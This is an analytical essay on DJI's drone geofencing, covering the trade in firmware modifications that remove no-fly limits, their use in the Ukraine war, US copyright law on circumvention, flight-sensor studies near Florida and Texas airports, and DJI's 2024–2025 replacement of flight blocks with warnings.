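DJI had helped create the demand for unlocked drones. In May 2017 it announced that owners, including existing ones, would have to activate their drones through a DJI account after installing the next firmware. If they installed it but didn't activate the drone, it would lose its live camera picture and could fly no more than 30 metres high or 50 metres away. Murison (2017), in *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy*, strongly advised readers against modifying their drones, but he also thought DJI had worded the announcement badly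 and should not have threatened its customers.

### DJI's updates and warnings

DJI issued a firmware update by early July. Murison reported that it also removed vulnerable firmware versions from its servers and automatically updated drones running them. On 1 August, DJI said in a published statement that the update fixed the reported problems and that the company would keep issuing updates against unauthorised modifications "without further announcement".

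The statement, which Murison covered in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (2017), also warned that DJI's warranty would not cover damage caused by a modification. Victor Wang, DJI's technology security director, said that modified drones could become unstable in flight. Christian Struwe, its head of European public policy, had told Vice that disabling one safety feature might accidentally disable others. DJI offered no crash figures, and it had a commercial interest in scaring owners away from modifying their drones. The warning was still plausible, because DJI's own engineers had caused unexpected flight behaviour with the Washington update of 2015, and outsiders altering the same firmware knew less about it and had less chance to test their changes.

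Struwe also called DJI's safety systems "advisory", even though the software could prevent a drone's motors from starting. Murison noted that GEO did more than give information and wished that DJI would admit it. Finisterre complained that DJI called the system advisory while enforcing it, and enforcing it badly. Calling the systems advisory may have helped DJI legally by leaving responsibility with the pilot. If DJI had promised to keep drones out of airports, it would have invited blame when one got in. DJI did not give this as its reason, but Murison thought that liability had begun to worry the company.

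The updates did not end the trade. One modifier told Murison that DJI's update had come out weeks before the August statement and that "we've been hacking along ever since". He was anonymous and clearly enjoying himself, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but later events support his claim. DJI's code continued to have weaknesses, as all complex software does. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* describes flaws that researchers found in several models and reported privately to DJI, which then fixed them. Seven years after the first updates, people could still buy software that opened no-fly zones.

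One buyer was Yinpiao Zhou, a Chinese citizen living in California. On 30 November 2024 he flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base for nearly an hour, reaching almost a mile in height. The base's equipment detected the drone, and security staff found Zhou in a neighboring park with the drone under his jacket. He admitted buying software online that let it fly higher and enter no-fly zones, according to an affidavit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese citizen allegedly photographed Vandenberg base with drone* (2024). He had searched for the base's drone rules a month before the flight. Neither the newspaper nor the prosecutors named the drone's manufacturer. It was most likely DJI, given the company's market share, but the case is stronger evidence about the trade in general than about DJI's patches.

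DJI's updates may still have deterred owners who would casually try a free modification but would not look for a new one after each update. Nobody has published figures on how many gave up.

### Modified drones in the war in Ukraine

Both Russia and Ukraine have used DJI drones in combat, although DJI opposes military use and stopped selling to both countries. Their forces typically get the drones through third parties and reprogram them to remove the restrictions, according to The Record's July 2025 news report *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

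The best-documented modified firmware is the Russian "1001". A volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, started a Telegram channel in early July 2023 and presented the first version a few weeks later. Shakirov traces its growth in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, using the group's own announcements. By August 2024 more than 400 service centres were installing it, and the group claimed to have modified over 90,000 drones. It claimed 100,000 on 16 August, 200,000 on 2 March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May.

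Samuel Bendett, an analyst, doubted the 90,000 figure, and DroneXL (2024) pointed out that nobody could verify the group's numbers independently. Shakirov accepts that the numbers are unproven but does not find them far-fetched. His check is simple. Between August 2024 and March 2025 the group claimed another 100,000 drones in 198 days:

100,000 drones ÷ 198 days ≈ 505 drones a day

505 drones a day ÷ 400 centres ≈ 1.3 drones a day at each centre

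That is a light workload, so the centres could have done what the group said. This doesn't prove that they did, and the group had an interest in looking successful. But even a tenth of the latest claim would be 25,000 drones, far too many to be the work of a few hobbyists.

The volunteers who removed DJI's controls also restricted who could get their firmware, which they did not publish. A service centre had to install it from a laptop that the group supplied, apparently so that only Russian fighters, not civilians or Ukrainians, would get it. Shakirov notes occasional reports of leaks. The arrangement also gave attackers a central target, and in July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the group's servers and shut them down. The group told operators to disconnect their laptops. Ukraine had attacked a different Russian project the year before. In *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure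 of Drone Control Software* (2024), Defence Intelligence of Ukraine took credit for disrupting software that Russian forces used to reprogram DJI drones.

### What US law says about altering a drone

American law treats entering forbidden airspace separately from modifying a drone. The flight is illegal whether or not the drone has been modified. The FAA told Popular Science for *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* that it does not require geofencing, so owners who removed DJI's zones were not removing something the agency had ordered DJI to install.

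Whether owners may legally alter a drone's firmware is mainly a question of copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Firmware is a copyrighted work, so an owner who breaks a digital lock to change it may violate section 1201 even without copying it for anyone else. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far the ban reaches. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers, one court held that the circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. Another rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a video game.

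Congress wrote some exceptions into the law, including one for certain kinds of security testing. The Copyright Office considers further exemptions every three years and recommends one only if the evidence favours it, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). The 2021 round let owners of consumer devices break a lock to repair them, but it defined repair as restoring the device to its original specifications or to authorised changes in them. Removing a geofence that works as DJI intended is hard to describe as a repair. The same round allowed lawful modifications to land vehicles and boats, but this did not cover drones. The exemptions could change in the round now in progress, which Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* describes.

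Sellers have less legal protection than drone owners, because Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in tools for breaking such locks, and the exemptions granted every three years do not lift that ban. However, Coptersafe operated from Russia, where an American court would have had trouble reaching it.

Under these rules, a surveyor who had FAA permission to fly over a roof, but bought a modification because DJI was slow to reply, would have flown lawfully and might still have broken copyright law. Prosecutors charged Zhou with violating national defence airspace and failing to register the drone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone* (2024). They did not charge him with altering its software. He pleaded guilty to the airspace offence and was sentenced to the four months he had already served in custody, as Brading reports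 in *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. The alteration could still have been illegal, but prosecutors did not need to argue about copyright because they could prove the airspace offence from the drone's location.

### Who wanted the limits gone

Brendan Schulman, DJI's policy chief, told Murison in July 2017 that "a very small minority of customers" were trying to get around the limits. He gave no number, and that minority could still have been thousands of people. Nobody has published a count of civilian modifications, either in total or by motive. The kind of evidence differs for each motive, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

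The argument that many of those who removed the limits were authorised pilots rests on DJI's own unlock process. Adam Welsh told Hollister that the company handled "a huge volume of absolutely legitimate" applications, so many pilots with permission did meet a block. But these applicants were using the official route, and it is unknown how many others gave up on it and bought a modification. Pilots had more reason to do so in 2017, before DJI sped up its reviews. Schulman said then that DJI took a few days to process a non-urgent request for a Restricted Zone, while Finisterre said that pilots waited weeks or heard nothing. Schulman also said that pilots were rarely grounded in front of clients, and that some of those who were had entered a wrong number or not updated their software.

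Other owners objected to the limits whether or not they had ever been affected by one. They believed that flight rules were a matter between the pilot and the government, and that a manufacturer should not enforce them on a drone it had already sold. Murison called one customer's Facebook post making this argument a fairly common view, though he thought most pilots accepted the need for rules. Social media complaints are a poor guide to how many owners objected to the limits or removed them, because annoyed customers post more than contented ones and complaining takes much less effort than removing a limit. Some people had both grievances. Finisterre said he had permission to fly in his local no-fly zone, and he also objected to the way DJI ran the system as a whole. He denied that his work encouraged dangerous flying.

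People intending harm are the hardest to count because they have the most reason to hide. The only large numbers come from the war, and DJI did not have soldiers on a front line in mind when it drew zones around airports. Outside war, an attacker may not need to modify the drone at all. In 2019 a man in the United States used a DJI drone to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house, and DJI's zones were not meant to protect ordinary houses. Zhou did need a modification, or thought he did, and he knew enough to look up the rules first. Investigators called his flight a threat to national security, but the charges concerned the airspace and the missing registration, and his conviction does not establish that he meant any harm.

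## Did the geofence keep drones out of restricted places?

DJI says few owners ever tried to remove the limits. For everyone else, we can judge the geofence by where their drones flew. Most of the public evidence comes from a group led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, which has recorded drone flights with radio sensors since 2018. In its first study, the group found almost no drones where DJI blocked flight and a great many where DJI only warned pilots. It is harder to say how much of that difference the blocks caused.

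### Nineteen days in Tampa

Wallace and colleagues put an AeroScope on the roof of a commercial building in Tampa and collected data for 19 days in February and March 2018. An AeroScope is a DJI device that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and logs the drone's location. It logged 320 detections. They discarded 50 that had no location and 12 from a period when the sensor was away at a demonstration, which left 258 detections of 77 drones.

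They then compared these with DJI's zones. Two zone types blocked flight by default: none of the 258 was in a Restricted Zone, and two were in Authorization Zones. Half (129) were in Enhanced Warning Zones, and 227 (88%) were in at least one Warning Zone. The counts add up to more than 258 because the zones overlap.

The paper concludes that geofences are "only effective if they impose some level of restriction upon the flight". It suggests that pilots stayed out of places where the drone would not fly, but elsewhere read the warnings and flew anyway.

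One cluster of flights shows why this worried them. It lay 1.4 miles north of Peter O. Knight, a small airport near downtown Tampa, directly in line with a runway. An aircraft descending at the standard angle of 3 degrees would pass over that spot at a height of

1.4 miles × 5,280 feet per mile × tan 3° ≈ 387 feet

The sensor logged 17 detections on the approach path between 300 and 400 feet. At most two were in a zone that DJI blocked, since the whole study recorded only two detections in blocked zones. Any warnings the pilots saw did not keep them off the approach path.

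### What a count of zero can show

The Tampa study could not count the flights that the geofence prevented, because a blocked flight left no data. Someone who drove to a field beside the airport and found that the motors would not start does not appear in it, just like someone who never thought of flying there. The study also missed anyone who read a warning and decided not to fly, so it could not show how often warnings worked.

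The Warning Zones around airports were also much larger than the Restricted Zones at their centres. Most detections were near buildings, with 38% near single-family houses and 27% near commercial or industrial sites. Few people live beside a runway, so Restricted Zones would have had fewer flights than Warning Zones even if DJI had blocked nothing.

**Illustration, with an invented share.** Suppose the blocks had no effect, and that 2% of all flying would naturally take place inside Restricted Zones. If the 258 detections were independent of each other, the chance of finding none there would be

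0.98²⁵⁸ ≈ 0.5%

That would be strong evidence that the blocks worked. But the detections came from only 77 drones, and a pilot who flies from the same garden every evening is making the same choice of place each time. Counting each drone once, the chance is

0.98⁷⁷ ≈ 21%

A result that would turn up by luck one time in five is weak evidence.

The same problem affects the finding that at least half of "operators" acknowledged a warning and flew anyway. The paper counted detections, and a building that briefly hid a drone from the sensor could split one flight into two. Eighty of the 258 logs lasted zero seconds, and 50 recorded a maximum altitude of zero feet, so some may not have been flights. The 50 logs discarded for lack of a location could have come from anywhere, including a Restricted Zone.

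Pilots who flew on after a warning did not necessarily break a rule. A hobbyist who saw DJI's warning and then phoned the airport, as the rules expected in 2018, would look the same in the data as one who ignored it. The study counted 93 possible violations of the FAA's Part 107 rules, but 47 of these were flights above 400 feet and 42 were flights at night. Only four involved entering the controlled airspace around Tampa International Airport, which is the kind of violation a geofence is meant to prevent. The study acknowledges that some of the 93 flights may have been legal, because the researchers could not check who had a waiver or was flying under the looser rules for hobbyists.

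Finally, the sensor detected only DJI drones, so another company's drone could have flown over the runway without appearing in the study.

The paper's conclusion is still probably right for people who stray into restricted airspace by accident, because a pilot can dismiss a message in a second but can't fly a drone whose motors won't start. The Tampa data cannot show how large the effect is.

### Flights inside the blocked zones at Daytona Beach

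The group repeated the exercise in May 2018 with an AeroScope on a three-storey building in Daytona Beach, Florida. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the device recorded 192 flights in 13 days, 190 of them with a usable location. Of these, 6.3% were in Restricted Zones and 7.4% in Authorization Zones, which works out at 12 and 14 flights. More than 85% were in one of the warning zones.

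The twelve flights in Restricted Zones may not have been failures of the geofence, because DJI designed those zones to have exceptions. The sensor recorded where a drone was, but not whether DJI had authorized the flight. Some of the pilots may have had an official unlock. According to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), the airport has many neighbours with a reason to request one. The report comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, and Wallace led this project too. Its sensors later detected college and school training flights just east of the airfield, and survey flights over an Amazon warehouse under construction beside it. Other pilots in 2018 may have been flying in the outer ring of the airport's zone, where DJI allowed flights below a set altitude, and others may have modified their drones.

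The two studies used the same kind of sensor within three months of each other, and one found no flights in Restricted Zones while the other found 12. With samples this small, the result can depend on who happens to work near the airport.

DJI's zones also allowed a lot of risky flying around Daytona Beach. The FAA's facility maps divide the airspace around an airport into a grid and give the greatest height the agency will readily approve in each square. At least 21.5% of the flights exceeded the height for their square. This was not yet illegal in itself, because LAANC had not reached Daytona Beach, but the maps are a fair guide to danger. One drone flew at 90 feet, close to a runway's approach path, seconds after an aircraft had probably descended through the same height. The researchers recommended that manufacturers match their geofences to the FAA's grid and require an unlock code in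 certain areas.

### Near-collisions at Dallas–Fort Worth

A much larger study looked at the danger itself. Wallace, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions*, used an AeroScope on the roof of a hotel at Dallas–Fort Worth International Airport. Between August 2018 and July 2021 it recorded 459,549 flights by 28,995 DJI drones. The researchers compared these with the positions that crewed aircraft broadcast, and looked for cases where a drone and an aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. They found 24, or

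459,549 flights ÷ 24 near-collisions ≈ 1 near-collision per 19,000 flights

Three drones accounted for 13 of the 24 close encounters. A Mavic 2, flying along the approach to one of the runways in 2020, came close to eight airliners in 84 minutes. A Matrice 200 came close to two helicopters and a light aircraft on three successive days, and a Phantom 4 Pro came close to two helicopters in one flight.

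DJI gave the researchers its zone maps, so they could check whether the geofence should have prevented these encounters. Eleven involved airliners, and ten of those were on the approach and departure paths at Dallas–Fort Worth, in areas where DJI's flight restrictions were active. The drone pilots had either received an unlock from DJI or bypassed the block, and the researchers could not tell which. A bypass seems more likely for the Mavic, because DJI asked for proof of permission before unlocking a Restricted Zone, and an airport would be very unlikely to allow a drone in the path of landing jets for 84 minutes.

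So the geofence let drones through in the place where a collision could kill the most people. But one drone caused eight of the ten encounters. The number of near-collisions also doesn't show how many the geofence prevented, because nobody knows how many of the other 28,992 drones would have gone near the runways if DJI had let them.

All seven helicopter encounters took place within 1.25 nautical miles of a heliport, but most of DJI's heliport zones reached only 500 metres and only warned pilots. Only two encounters were close enough to a heliport for a drone pilot standing nearby to have seen the warning. DJI had not tried to block these flights, so they help in judging where it drew its zones but not whether its blocks worked. The researchers suggested extending the warnings to 1.5 nautical miles.

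In at least 18 of the 24 cases, the drone was above the height limit for its location. The paper's conclusion gives 23, which conflicts with its finding that four of the drones were outside the FAA's grid and well below 400 feet. On either count, the pilots in most cases also appear to have been breaking a height rule.

### A prediction of more incursions

In March 2025, two months after DJI replaced its flight blocks in the United States with warnings, ASSURE predicted that the change would "likely increase incursions" into temporary flight restrictions, critical infrastructure and other protected places, including airports. It said the exact effect was unknown because its data covered November 2023 to November 2024, before the change.

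The prediction rested on two observations: DJI made most of the drones in the air, and drones were already flying over restricted places. In Terre Haute, Indiana, a drone had taken off from a fast-food restaurant and flown over a federal prison and then the county jail. In July 2024 the FAA banned flights over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit, and the sensors picked up two DJI drones near the protected site during the ban. The researchers suspected one belonged to the police. The other had a poor view of the site, and its position did not suggest it was there for security.

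These cases happened while DJI's blocks were still on, so they can equally support the opposite prediction. If pilots could already reach such places, with or without an unlock, then removing the blocks would change less than ASSURE feared. ASSURE's prediction is strongest for people who had been stopped by the blocks and had never looked for a way around them, but the sensors could not count those people.

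ASSURE's follow-up study used 2025 data from 166 sensors at 64 locations. It found that 58.0% of drone operations were above the height limit on the FAA's grid, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. In the earlier data, the figure was 48.1% at Daytona Beach and 26.3% at Terre Haute. DroneXL (2026) concluded that DJI's geofencing "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions".

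The geofence mostly did not keep drones out. DJI's old zones did not follow the FAA's grid, and in most controlled airspace they only warned pilots. The figures are also hard to compare, since the later study covered many more places. Even at a single airport, the result depends on what the researchers count. At Daytona Beach in 2024, 161 of 335 flights (48.1%) went above the limit, but 88.6% of the position messages from those drones came from above it, because drones send more messages on longer flights. Counting messages instead of flights can change the figure by 40 points, so a rise from 48% to 58% means little.

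ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes the new findings as preliminary. A better test would compare flight counts inside DJI's old Restricted Zones before and after January 2025, using the same airports and sensors. The published summaries do not include this comparison.

### Drone sightings before and after January 2025

The longest-running figures are the FAA's counts of reported drone sightings. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* publishes reports from pilots, the public and the police in quarterly files. The totals below for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event*, and the rest come from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026).

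| Quarter | Reported sightings | DJI's American blocks |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 327 | On |
| January–March 2025 | 411 | Replaced with warnings from 13 January |
| April–June 2025 | 617 | Off |
| July–September 2025 | 532 | Off |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | Off |
| January–March 2026 | 320 | Off |
| April–June 2026 | 601 | Off |

Sightings rise in warm weather, so it is fairer to compare the same quarter across years. Sightings were about 26% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2024, which fits ASSURE's prediction. But in the first quarter of 2026, with the blocks still off, they were below their 2024 level. Second-quarter sightings also fell slightly from 2025 to 2026.

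The jump in early 2025 has another plausible cause. Late in 2024, people in New Jersey and nearby states reported a wave of "mystery drones". The White House later said that the FAA had authorised the drones flying over New Jersey in large numbers. Weeks of national news coverage of the sightings probably made people more likely to report a light in the sky. The timing also fits DJI's change poorly, because owners had to update their apps to get the new map, so any effect should have grown through 2025 and into 2026.

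The four quarters of 2025 add up to 1,864 sightings, about 28% fewer than the 2,595 that Wallace and colleagues give for 2021, when DJI's blocks were in force.

Sightings are too poor a measure to show that removing the blocks did no harm. Many of the reports can't be confirmed, and some are wrong. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines jet reported a possible drone near Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of one after a review with the FBI and local police. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into New York's Kennedy airport, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. In 2021 news outlets reported that a drone had struck an airliner leaving Chicago, but the FAA later said it had probably been a balloon.

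Some sightings, even if accurate, could have little to do with DJI's zones. The Debrief describes a cargo pilot who reported a drone three to four feet long at 15,500 feet, far above DJI's height limit of 500 metres (about 1,640 feet). The lists give each sighting's location and the height of the crewed aircraft, but a pilot who glimpses a drone for a second can seldom tell who made it.

Pilots also fail to see most drones, so sightings can differ widely from what sensors detect. Reports from Dallas, Fort Worth and the airport between them fell from 71 in 2019 to 66 in 2020, while the near-collisions found by the Dallas study rose from one to 14. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because many aircraft did not have to broadcast their positions until January 2020, and the Mavic accounts for eight of the 14. Still, the sightings alone would have suggested that 2020 was slightly safer.

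Even a perfect count of sightings would need to be adjusted for the number of flights. The FAA issued 9.2% more instant approvals through LAANC in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. If drone flights overall grew at a similar rate, a flat number of sightings would mean fewer sightings per flight.

The sightings can rule out an enormous change, because pilots would have noticed if drones had started to swarm over runways once DJI stopped blocking them. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that one in twenty of the sightings in early 2024, or about 16, involved a drone in a zone that DJI blocked. If such flights doubled, the total would rise from 327 to 343. The actual count rose by 84 the next year and fell by 91 the year after, so nobody would spot the extra 16.

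### Wildfires, farmland and Europe

According to a DroneXL headline, there were 218 drone incursions at wildfires in 2025. That total depends on how many fires there were, how long they burned and how many aircraft crews were overhead to notice a drone, so a single year's figure doesn't show what effect geofencing had. Wildfire incursions are also a poor measure of the effect of removing the blocks, because pilots could already unlock most of DJI's temporary restrictions themselves. In the best-known accident, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025, a few days before DJI removed the blocks.

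Reports from farmland provide a rough check on the other figures. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports a rise in encounters between drones and the aircraft that spray crops. Most fields are far from the airports and prisons on DJI's map, so the removal of the blocks can hardly explain much of that rise. More drones in the air or more willingness to report them would explain it better, and either could also increase reported sightings near airports.

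DJI said that its earlier switch to warnings in parts of Europe had shown no increase in risk. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and it did not publish flight data that would let anyone check whether this was true. European sightings have the same weakness as American ones. DroneLife reported that Danish investigators found no proof that drones had caused a shutdown at Copenhagen airport. European officials also suspect Russia of sending many of the drones seen near military bases, according to The Debrief, and a state that wants to spy on a base is unlikely to be deterred by the settings on a consumer drone.

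Europe could still have provided a better test than the United States. DJI removed the blocks at different times in different countries, so researchers could have compared flights near airports in a country that had lost them with flights in one that still had them. A rise in both countries would have suggested that people were flying more in general, while a rise only in the first would have suggested that removing the blocks was the cause.

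## Why did DJI stop blocking flights, and what replaced the blocks?

DJI withdrew its blocks one group of countries at a time, over almost two years. It gave much the same explanation throughout, saying that drone rules had matured since 2013 and that the pilot, not the manufacturer, was responsible for following them.

### From blocks to warnings

The change began on 4 January 2024, when DJI (2024) announced that it would load zone data from national aviation authorities into GEO, starting with ten European countries whose digital maps met a shared technical standard. It promised pilots "more freedom to fly" but did not say explicitly that its drones would stop blocking flights. The European change caused no controversy, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). The vague wording may be one reason.

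| Start | Where |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania, Switzerland and the UK |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The United States (from 13 January) and the remaining EU countries |
| November 2025 | "All remaining international markets", in phases |

In the United States, DJI replaced its own map with the FAA's data and turned Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. The drone's motors used to stay off in these zones, but now the app shows an alert and lets the pilot fly. The pilot still needs the FAA's permission in controlled airspace, but DJI no longer asks to see it. DJI did not say whether the app would still warn pilots about a prison or power plant that was on DJI's map but missing from the FAA's data.

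DJI (2025) extended the change to its other markets from 17 November and planned to include agricultural drones from December. It also planned to close its unlock request service in early 2026, because users would no longer need unlocks.

### The pilot's responsibility

Speaking to Hollister, DJI's Adam Welsh defended the decision by comparing a drone to a light aircraft. A Cessna does not stop its pilot from flying anywhere, he said, and the pilot has to know where it is legal to fly. He said regulators had kept to the principle that the operator should be in control at all times, and that DJI was following them.

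Hollister objected that he had always taken this principle to mean that someone must be flying the drone and watching where it goes, not that they may fly wherever they like. His objection was reasonable, because a rule about responsibility determines whom to punish after an illegal flight but does not stop a manufacturer from making the flight harder. American pilots were just as responsible while DJI's blocks were on. When the Brooklyn hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter in 2017, investigators blamed his flying, not DJI's app.

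The comparison with a Cessna also leaves out the training a Cessna pilot needs. Welsh himself said that when DJI started, anyone could go to an electronics shop and be "up in the sky" within 30 minutes.

DJI does not always leave decisions to the pilot. It still advertises a function that flies the drone home by itself if the drone loses its connection or its battery runs critically low. Most pilots are glad of that, because the drone does what they would have wanted. But a geofence could block a pilot who had every right to fly, which is a more serious objection to geofencing than the general principle that pilots are responsible.

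DJI also claimed in January 2025 that GEO had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That was inaccurate, as was calling the system advisory in 2017.

### What regulators had and had not required

DJI argued that regulators, including the FAA, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had passed over geofencing for more than a decade in favor of Remote ID, LAANC and training. The factual claim is correct for at least the United States, as the FAA confirmed in a statement to Hunterbrook for *CHINA'S DJI, WORLD'S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*.

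Some American officials saw a need for the blocks. Within days of the White House crash, Senator Schumer urged the FAA to require them, according to Robohub's *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures* (2015). Senator Feinstein complained that the agency lacked the power to require them.

Hollister asked whether regulators had held back because DJI's geofence already covered most drones. Welsh called that a bad argument, because relying on DJI's geofence would leave a French or American drone free to fly where a DJI drone could not. His answer explains why that would have been poor policy, but it doesn't show that no regulator relied on DJI. He also said that regulators had "never really espoused an opinion one way or another" and that none had directly asked DJI to remove the blocks. If so, their silence doesn't show whether they wanted the blocks kept or dropped.

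The European Union chose rules that call for geo-awareness, which means giving pilots official information about where they may fly. According to DJI's summary, every manufacturer has had to let users download and display the zone data of EASA's member states since January 2024, and operators are responsible for having the latest version before they fly. DJI pointed readers to Regulation 2019/945, the EU's technical rules for drones.

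This is close to what DJI's drones now do everywhere, and it helps explain why DJI started with the European countries whose maps were ready. But by DJI's own summary, the rules require drones to display the official zones, and a drone that also refused to enter a few of them would still comply. The EU rules made DJI's old map less necessary, but DJI itself decided to drop the blocks.

DJI's argument may not apply to China, its home country. None of the regulators it named is Chinese, and "all remaining international markets" could exclude mainland China. Beijing tightened its drone restrictions in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (2026), but a restriction on flying binds pilots, whereas a geofencing requirement would bind manufacturers. DJI's statements to Western customers do not establish whether Chinese law contains such a requirement.

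### Determined pilots and careless ones

Welsh told Hollister that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong". The trade in modified drones supports his claim. But a safeguard can be worth having even if it only prevents mistakes. DJI had designed the zones to prevent accidents, and in the same answer Welsh accepted that they had kept newcomers out of certain areas.

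Brendan Schulman, who had led the work on GEO before leaving DJI, made this case against his old employer. In posts quoted by Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he said there was "substantial evidence" that risk-based geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace. The system was partly his own work, so he had a reputation to protect, and his posts did not set out the evidence. But few people had been better placed to see DJI's internal data.

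Tom Adams, who used to work on a team that protected restricted airspace from drones, recalled in Commercial UAV News "dozens and dozens" of occasions when his team detected a DJI drone or its controller switching off and on. The pilots were evidently trying to find out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find them and explain the rules before the drones took off.

The flight studies could not count these people, but Adams's team saw them try. His account is good evidence that such attempts happened, but he gave no dates, places or totals, so it does not show how common they were. He also thought that some of these pilots may have known about the restriction and not cared, but the block still delayed them.

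Adams, by then director of public safety at DroneShield, a company that sells defences against drones, predicted that incidents would "most certainly" rise. A rise would be good for his employer's business, but he also told readers to take a deep breath, agreed with DJI that pilots must check the airspace, and said the change would not alter how security teams work.

Other critics had more obvious interests. Mary-Lou Smulders, marketing chief at the drone detection company Dedrone, said in another Commercial UAV News article that she worried even more about amateurs who did not realise what they were doing than about malicious pilots. The distinction is sensible, but she also promoted Dedrone's detection network in the interview. Sentrycs, which also sells counter-drone systems, praised its own product after discussing the change. Hunterbrook, which has an affiliated investment fund, named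 companies that might benefit from the change, although it disclosed that the fund held no related positions at the time of publication. The critics may still be right, but their interests mean that their predictions need support from flight data, and the public data so far are too weak to confirm or refute them.

### A better map, and the White House

DJI complained, fairly, that its own map did not match the FAA's. That was a reason to replace the map, but the same update also removed the blocks. DJI could have loaded the FAA's data and kept blocking flights in the riskiest areas. Blocking all controlled airspace would have created far more unlock requests for DJI's staff and made more pilots wait, because that airspace covers so much of urban America. A drone that unlocked itself on receiving a LAANC approval might have avoided the delay. Neither DJI's announcement nor Welsh's interview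 explains why the company did not do this.

The case for removing the blocks is weakest at the most sensitive sites. Hollister asked why DJI had not kept them for military bases, nuclear plants and the White House. Welsh replied that DJI had considered keeping blocks in "certain specific areas" but decided this would still take responsibility away from the operator. His colleague Wayne Baker added that the fences around a military base belong to the base, not to carmakers. He suggested that drone detection equipment had matured enough to help protect such places.

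Welsh's answer is consistent, but it gives no practical reason for removing every block. Few people who use drones for work, such as roofing surveyors, need to fly over places like the White House, so keeping a short list of permanent blocks would have made little extra work for DJI and delayed few pilots. Those blocks could have stopped a tourist with a new drone, though not a determined attacker. Baker's comparison is also weak, because a base can fence off a road but not its airspace, and by his own account the New York police were still asking Congress for the power to act against drones.

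### The firefighting plane over Los Angeles

A drone collision four days before the American change took effect made the announcement look worse. On 9 January 2025, Peter Tripp Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to see the damage from the Palisades wildfire. His lawyer later said he was looking for a friend's house. He flew the drone at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). It hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane from Quebec that collects and drops water.

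AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. The drone left a hole of about three by six inches in the plane's left wing. The two crew members landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days at the height of the emergency.

Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, 2025). The restitution covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the plane while it could not fly. The judge said the flight could have brought the plane down and that a prison term was necessary to deter others.

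Smulders warned that, with the blocks gone, "things like that could happen more often". The collision shows how much damage one small drone can do, but it can't show the effect of removing the blocks, because it happened before DJI removed them. If anything, it counts against the old system, since the drone flew around the fires despite an FAA ban on drone flights there.

DJI's zone over the fires had two weaknesses: pilots could unlock it themselves, and it never reached a drone whose pilot had not gone online. Akemann's lawyers said in a statement to NBC Los Angeles (*Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper*, 2025) that he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed, but they did not say how. Their account could be true if the restriction never reached his drone. He might have taken the lack of a block as permission, much as the Brooklyn hobbyist took the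 lack of a warning in 2017.

Akil Davis, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, dismissed that sort of excuse. "If firefighters are putting out a fire with aircraft that should be a clue," he said, according to Newsday's *Man agrees to plead guilty for flying drone that damaged firefighting aircraft* (2025).

Other pilots besides Akemann flew drones over the Los Angeles fires without authorisation, and the FBI counted incidents "well into the double digits" within the first few days. In 2019, the US Forest Service reported at least 20 unauthorised flights over or near wildfires, nine of which temporarily halted aerial firefighting, according to Winton and Fry (2025), in *Drone pilot agrees to plead guilty in collision that grounded aircraft*. DJI's geofencing was in full operation that year. The new warnings share one of its weaknesses, which is that pilots have to go online for current airspace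 data.

### Liability, rivals and politics

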